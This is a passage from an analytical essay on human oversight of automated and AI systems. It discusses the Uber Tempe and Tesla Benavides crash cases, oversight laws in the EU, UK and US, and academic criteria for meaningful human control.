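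NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reconstructs the last few seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her, but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within Uber's limits on its braking. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator to do so. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was still travelling at 63 km/h.

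An alert driver would have had time to stop if Herzberg was visible early enough. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop. The car was about 113 metres away when its system first detected Herzberg, so a driver who saw her then could have waited more than four seconds before braking. When Vasquez looked up, the car was only about 20 metres away, too close to stop in time even if she had braked instantly.

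The software could also have made the crash less severe. Marc Green's *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, says the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before it alerted Vasquez. Uber had added this delay to reduce false alarms. If the car had braked hard at once, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to work, it would have hit Herzberg at about 39 km/h.

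The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not taking adequate measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests.

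The case for holding Vasquez responsible is strong. Uber employed her to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports her lawyers' response that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program used by Uber employees. If her lawyers are right, the distraction came partly from her job.

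Marc Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but calls its ranking of causes astonishing. The NTSB's own report explains that people are bad at monitoring a system that nearly always works, and Vasquez had completed the same route 72 times. Uber had far more time than she did to prevent the crash, but it had removed the second employee who used to ride along. Green suspects that investigators tend to label the last event before a crash its "probable cause" and everything earlier a "contributing factor". The label sounds like a verdict on who was most at fault, although the NTSB's task is to explain accidents, not to assign blame.

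This criticism is persuasive about the ranking but less so about Vasquez. Complacency explains why some operator would eventually miss a hazard, but it does not show that an operator could not help looking at a phone for much of a trip. Marc Green also doubts that every attentive driver would have avoided Herzberg. He thinks Herzberg's own behaviour was probably the major cause, a view that few people who blame Uber would accept.

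Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but later charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone. Arizona's governor banned Uber from testing self-driving cars in the state, and the company withdrew its cars from Arizona.

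### Benavides v. Tesla

A year after the Tempe crash, another driver looked down for a phone and crashed, but this time a jury heard a case against the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was limited to 72 km/h on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 100 km/h. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

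The main facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which gave him about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he believed Autopilot would not let the car hit a parked vehicle.

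The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. About a minute before the crash, it had displayed a message saying that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

Tesla also had evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which it turned off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla did not restrict his use of the system or give him more training.

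The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed the car to block Autopilot on roads for which it was not intended, monitor drivers' attention better and brake for obstacles outside its lane. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs also objected to Tesla's marketing. A commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

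In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) calls McGee the sole cause of the crash. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator, that its car met or exceeded industry standards, and that it had warned McGee repeatedly. It also argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury by bringing up other accidents, statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and accusations that it had hidden data. Tesla further argued that holding it liable would discourage manufacturers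 from adding safety features that a few reckless drivers might abuse.

The argument about the accelerator is strong against the theory that the car should have braked, but weaker against the other two theories, which concern whether McGee should have been using Autopilot there at all. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts had not named a comparable 2019 car with all three features, but some cars may have had one or two of them. The experts also conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot. It is therefore uncertain whether a different design would have saved Benavides Leon.

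Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warn in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there and be hit from behind. Ford gave a similar reason for making its cruise control ignore stationary cars.

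The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that Tesla followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and bore less of the fault than McGee. A Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, in 2025. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

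The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that the driver shares responsibility but says Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

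### What two cases can show

In both cases, most of the blame fell on the person nearest the controls. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and she was the only person convicted of a crime. McGee received two thirds of the fault. Neither case fits the crumple zone idea perfectly, because both people probably would have had time to prevent the crash if they had been watching. But each company had decided how much to rely on that person's attention, and had reason to know it might fail.

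The Florida verdict shows that a court can hold the designer responsible without clearing the driver. Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would be too lenient on manufacturers when both the driver and the car made mistakes. The Florida jury did blame the driver more than Tesla, but it ordered Tesla to pay more than five times its share of the compensation.

The different outcomes partly reflect different kinds of law. Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whether someone had committed a crime, while the Florida jury had to decide who should pay for a defective product. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. Prosecutors have also charged an ordinary driver. Transport Topics reports that a Tesla owner in California faced vehicular manslaughter charges in 2022, after the car ran a red light on Autopilot in December 2019 and killed two people.

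Two American cases cannot show how often operators or companies take the blame. Most disputes never produce a finding that outsiders can study. Insurance Journal notes that many earlier lawsuits over Tesla's automated driving were settled or dismissed before trial. Parties who go to trial may have unusually strong evidence or unusually large losses.

The victims in the Benavides case were also unusual because they were not driving. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person who dies is the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Most US states deny compensation to people who bear most of the fault for their own injuries. If McGee, the driver, had died instead and a jury had divided the fault the same way, his family would have received nothing from Tesla in most states.

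## What laws require of human oversight

Lawmakers can decide what an organisation must do before it relies on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, whereas a jury divides the blame after someone has been hurt. Many laws now require such a person, but few require evidence that the person catches mistakes.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green's 2022 article surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court rulings on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by software, 14 stress that a person keeps the discretion to disagree with the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

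The restrictions on fully automated decisions are the easiest to get around. Most of the controversial government systems already leave the final decision to a person, so these laws do not affect them. An agency whose system is covered can avoid the restrictions by having someone approve every output. Many of the policies also let people ask for a human to review the decision, but that puts the burden on people it has already harmed, who may not know they have this right.

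The policies that stress discretion mostly concern risk scores in American criminal courts and child welfare. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the program. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show them to judges if they may not change any.

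When American judges do use their discretion, they often overrule a recommendation to release a defendant. Discretion can also add its own bias. Green cites evidence that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

None of the seven policies that ask for "meaningful" human involvement defines it precisely. They suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information. Judges can already disagree with a risk score, and the experiments on explanations and training give little reason to expect that understanding the algorithm or considering other information would help much.

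Green also objects that an ineffective reviewer can do damage by making a bad system look acceptable. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies that supplied the technology blamed its users, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work.

A careful detective could not have made up for the system's errors, so the decision to buy the system mattered most. Suppose the system produces 100 matches, of which 96 are wrong, and the detective rejects 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. About ten wrong matches and four right ones remain, so roughly 70% of the remaining suspects are the wrong people.

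Green therefore wants *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. If a decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, the agency should leave the decision mostly to the algorithm, because too much human involvement could worsen the results. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

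Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm would have to test people and the algorithm together, first with lay people and then with the staff who will do the job, and keep monitoring the combination afterwards. It would also have to publish its findings and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. Green models this last step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for new surveillance technology. A council could approve a report as carelessly as a clerk approves a file, but it would do so in public with the evidence available, so its members would find it harder to blame the clerk later.

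### Dignity, appeals and better rules

Green judges human oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions, but oversight can also protect people's dignity and give them someone to appeal to. A public review held before the agency bought the software cannot do that. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) argues that oversight has to include the person affected, who needs to know that an AI was involved and have an effective way to challenge the result. Crick is a scientific adviser to the UK government but writes in a personal capacity.

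This reply is right about appeals, but it is a weak defense of most of the reviewers in Green's survey, who review files before a decision is issued and never meet the people affected.

Another reply is that lawmakers could write better rules. Green accepts that oversight can probably improve, but calls how far it can improve an open empirical question. One evaluation in the survey found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Laws could make such results more likely by requiring that overseers have training, time and authority, instead of requiring only that a person be involved. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far. Green surveyed it as a proposal, and the final version covers the overseers in more detail.

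### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

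Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that punished its staff for disagreeing with an algorithm could hardly claim that they had the authority to override it. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Together, the two articles cover most of the five steps of an override. Article 14 deals with noticing, judging and whether the act takes effect, while the word "authority" in Article 26 concerns whether the person is free to act. Time gets the least attention. Neither article sets a minimum review time per case, although "support" could be read to include enough hours to do the work.

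Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but the students in Skitka's experiment showed this bias even though they knew their automated aid could be wrong.

The most concrete rule concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 9% get past both. But the checkers look at the same two photographs, so the same resemblances may fool them both. If that always happens, 30% of false matches still get through.

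### Does anyone have to prove that it works?

When Green wrote, no policy in the survey required anyone to test how well people and an algorithm worked together before the algorithm went into use. The AI Act partly fills this gap. Providers must test high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, including that people can oversee them effectively, and must assess in their technical documents what oversight measures the systems need. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score customers' credit, must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of how the system affects people's rights.

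None of these duties sets a minimum level of performance for human oversight. The provider must declare how accurate the system is, but not what share of its errors a typical reviewer catches or how many correct outputs the reviewer overturns. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. Nobody has to test reviewers with planted errors, so a company could meet the requirements with a well-designed screen, a training course and an untested reviewer.

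A regulator could read "effectively overseen" more strictly and ask for test results. Companies would have a reason to produce those results, because fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Act does not specify who compensates a victim. That depends on national law and on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

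The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its human oversight duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and migration, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Job applicants will therefore not have the protection of Article 14 until December 2027.

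Unlike some other laws, the EU AI Act gives companies no incentive to add a human reviewer just to avoid its high-risk rules. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines state that adding a person does not change whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. An employer cannot avoid the rules for software that ranks applicants by having a manager approve the ranking. The guidelines also treat linked AI agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work into tasks that look harmless on their own.

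### When adding a person changes the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions the person has explicitly consented to and decisions necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply.

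The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards that let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

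Much therefore depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, notes that under this law human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that organisations must also provide it.

The first role gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Suppose an employer uses software to reject 10,000 job applicants. Reviewing the rejections would take about 14 hours at five seconds each, or about 667 hours at four minutes each. If the employer can pass off the 14 hours as meaningful involvement, it can avoid telling applicants about the automated decision and handling their challenges, and the applicants lose those rights.

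Organisations respond to this incentive. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the earlier UK rules, observed that many AI systems produce recommendations rather than decisions because the rules applied only when no human intervened. Such rules can lead an organisation to involve a person in the decision, or merely to relabel the output as a recommendation.

The new British rules may weaken the incentive to pretend that a person decided. Companies used to need one of the exceptions to make such decisions automatically, but now they mostly need only to provide the safeguards. A company willing to hear complaints therefore has less to gain from pretending. The incentive remains strong for decisions that use health records or other sensitive data, which Article 22B still restricts.

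### What counts as meaningful in Britain

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has tried to stop organisations from using token reviewers. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), asks for a reviewer who takes the relevant facts into account, has the authority to change the outcome and has enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer must assess every decision about a person before it takes effect, while it can still be changed, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

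Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because the decisions that nobody checks remain fully automated. In the ICO's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per claim, would fail this test. But a reviewer can pass it and still be ineffective. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment reviewed every case and could reject any recommendation, yet the failing AI still made them less accurate. The guidance describes the conditions for good oversight but includes no measure of whether the oversight works. Random checks by an independent expert would be the obvious way to measure this, though the ICO rightly refuses to accept them as a substitute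 for review.

Organisations are also poor judges of whether their own reviewers influence decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. It also says that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and suggests that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved.

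The ICO, the British regulator, gathered evidence on recruitment from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of these employers had thought they were using decision support, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The study cannot show how common the problem is across Britain, because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them. It may understate the problem, since companies with something to hide would have been less likely to volunteer.

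An applicant cannot easily correct such a mistake, because a rejection looks the same from outside whether a manager considered it for ten minutes or nobody read it. An employer that wrongly classes its software as decision support may also never tell applicants that they have a right to contest an automated decision.

### Courts and the person who signs

Judges have sometimes considered how a decision was made in practice, not just who formally made it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 of the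 GDPR, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what the employees knew or were qualified to judge. It is sensible to require the company to show that human review was real, since only the company has the records.

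In *Bridges* (2020), Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that real human review was not enough to meet a police force's legal duty to consider discrimination. South Wales Police scanned faces in public places, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court reasoned that people also make mistakes when identifying faces, and held that the police should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

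That ruling concerned equality law, but a similar duty might apply to other official decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) starts from a gap in the new British rules. Suppose a benefits office refuses two claims because of the same software error. In the first case, the software decides alone, and the claimant gets the safeguards in Article 22C. In the second, an official reads the file properly and accepts the software's recommendation. Because the official's involvement is meaningful, the second claimant does not get those safeguards, even though the AI may have determined the outcome just as much.

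As a remedy, Huq proposes a rule from the 1976 *Tameside* case about grammar schools, in which the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. The judges considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils for its grammar schools if teachers carried out their threat not to cooperate. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI should likewise have to find out whether it is reliable and suitable for the task.

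This would direct attention to the authority that chose the system, which is also what Green wants. But the *Tameside* standard is easy to meet. Public bodies mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough when AI threatens people's rights. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because the more an authority relies on an AI, the less rational it is to know nothing about the AI's reliability. Even so, a claimant would have to go to court to find out what the authority knew.

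### The Joint Committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, has called for more than guidance. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which it published on 14 September 2026, describes the existing law as patchy and confused. On automated decisions, it warns that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick says the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

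The committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. This resembles the moral crumple zone, but for organisations rather than individuals, with a small council or hospital taking the blame for a system it could neither inspect nor change. The committee thinks whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it.

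*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that MPs and peers made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. They also want an AI bill, a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems. These proposals are not law. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

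### Cars that must cope without the driver

Vehicle regulators have mostly avoided the word "meaningful" and specified times in seconds instead. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act largely do not apply to cars, which are left to vehicle law. UN Regulation 157, which applies in the EU, the UK and Japan, among other places, covers conditionally automated cars that keep their lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but regulators later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

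The car must make a takeover request more insistent within four seconds of issuing it, and must add a physical warning, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, but may start sooner if it has a severe fault.

At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for ten seconds would travel 361 metres. Slowing at 4 metres per second squared, about as hard as the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, would take another 163 metres. The car therefore needs more than half a kilometre to stop if the driver never wakes up. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres.

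Some hazards, such as a child on the road, appear too late for the car to hand control to a driver who is reading, so the regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The car must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and apparently awake, and issue a takeover request if the driver doesn't respond to a warning.

These rules matter most for drivers who respond very late or not at all. An ordinary time budget does not protect them from a crash. Under Regulation 157, the car stops if they do not respond in time. Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous, because a lorry may be close behind, but it is much safer than continuing unsupervised at full speed.

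Approval authorities test whether the car issues the request, detects an absent driver and stops. They do not have to establish what share of ordinary drivers would take over well within ten seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel after six seconds and swerves into the next lane still counts as having responded. The regulation therefore makes it fairly safe for a driver not to respond, but largely fails to address mistakes drivers make when they take over.

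The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules on blame and counts a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road in order to intervene. This excludes partial automation, so a car that misses stopped lorries cannot qualify just because the manufacturer requires a driver to watch for them.

While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, cannot be convicted of an offence that arises from how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while the user is reading email, the user has not committed a driving offence. A licensed company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts, and must stay fit to drive.

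After a takeover request, the user has a set period to respond. Once it ends, the user loses the immunity and can again be liable for how the car is driven, which gives them a reason to respond. The company must still design the car to deal safely with a user who does not respond, so the response is not the only protection.

Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays injured people before fault is settled and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers wrongly think a car drives itself, and creates inspectors to find the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had immunity under these rules, because Vasquez was supervising a test vehicle and McGee was using partial automation. The government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half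 of 2027, so nobody knows yet how courts will treat a driver who takes over slightly too late.

### American rules on insurance and weapons

The United States has no general law on human oversight of AI, so the requirements depend on the field and often on the state. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

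These laws specify what the doctor must do, which makes them harder to satisfy with a batch of signatures. They still set no minimum review time and no limit on how many denials may be wrong. California requires insurers to open their AI tools to inspection and to review the tools' performance regularly, but these checks do not show whether the doctor would catch the tools' errors.

These state laws also have limited reach. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans that their employer funds itself, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. Private Medicare plans follow separate federal rules. Under those rules, an algorithm may assist with a decision, but the insurer must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other suitable professional must review any denial made on medical grounds.

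For weapons, the main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself if a commander has used enough judgment in deciding when, where and against what to switch it on.

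The directive is vague about judgement but sets specific requirements for testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

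This is closer to Green's proposal than most civilian law is, except that the public has little part in it, since outsiders usually see neither the test results nor the approvals. The directive also covers only weapons, so a program that just proposes targets for officers to approve probably falls outside it. It may therefore have had little bearing on how the US military used Maven before the strike in Minab. The directive can change without a vote in Congress.

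The table compares the main rules. "Tested" refers to how the person and the system work together, not only to the system's accuracy.

| Rule | Who must make the override workable | Is its effectiveness tested? | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider designs for it; deployer supplies competent staff | Partly: general testing duties, but no required catch rate | Provider and deployer face fines; other laws decide compensation |
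| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation that controls the data | No | That organisation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisation that controls the data | No: draft guidance asks for records of each review | That organisation |
| UN Regulation 157 | Car manufacturer | Partly: tests of requests and stopping, but no required rate of safe takeovers | National law decides |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Company licensed to answer for the car | Partly: the car must pass a safety test and cope if the user does not respond | Insurer pays victims first; company answers to the regulator; user can be liable after the takeover period |
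| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Health insurer | No: insurers review the tool, not the doctor's catch rate | Insurer |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Weapon's developers and military commanders | Yes, in realistic conditions, but results are rarely public | Commanders and operators answer under the law of war; no right to compensation |

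## Criteria and tests for a meaningful override

Few laws require anyone to check whether a human override works, so companies and inspectors who want to know need their own criteria. Researchers have proposed several. Some cover only the person who holds the override, while others also cover the people who design the system and organise the work.

### What the person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

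- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what effects it has. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a right to object in an office where nobody acts on objections.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to see that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who is drunk or exhausted may fail this condition, and so may a healthy person whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
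- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises university admissions software could meet the first three conditions and use the override to reject good applicants.

The fourth condition adds to the five steps of an override by requiring good intentions, which the steps only assume. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the first three conditions are roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, so these conditions can help identify a moral crumple zone.

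### What the whole system needs

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) locate control in the whole system of people and machines. They set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the facts and reasons that matter morally to the people behind it. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Lending software has the same fault if it refuses people because of their postcode rather than their inability to repay.

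*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both parts of the condition. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) applies this condition to the Uber crash in Tempe. Naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

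Baum and Laux would not count a compulsory signature as oversight. They also ask whether the overseer could have reached the same judgement without the system. A radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history could. A doctor who has relied on a warning system for years may have adopted its criteria for danger, and may share its blind spots even when overriding it.

The most recent framework, by Gaube and colleagues, came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and divide the work into three layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual AI reports, a developer looks for errors that build up over many patients, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. An organisation using their template writes down who watches which signals and when they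 should step in. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other.

### Where the proposals disagree

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system can be under meaningful control without anyone watching it. They suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still meet this standard if planners gave it separate lanes. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by a person, so under their definition separate lanes would make the car safer but would not count as oversight.

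The proposals also differ on whether to judge the person's abilities or the results. An attentive, well-informed supervisor of a nearly perfect system meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions but scores low on the Dagstuhl measure, harm reduction, because there is little harm to prevent. Results matter more to a company deciding whether to keep a safeguard, while abilities matter more to a court deciding whether blame is fair.

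Researchers also disagree about whether meaningful control requires good intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a crude weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly responsible. Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition excludes this commander.

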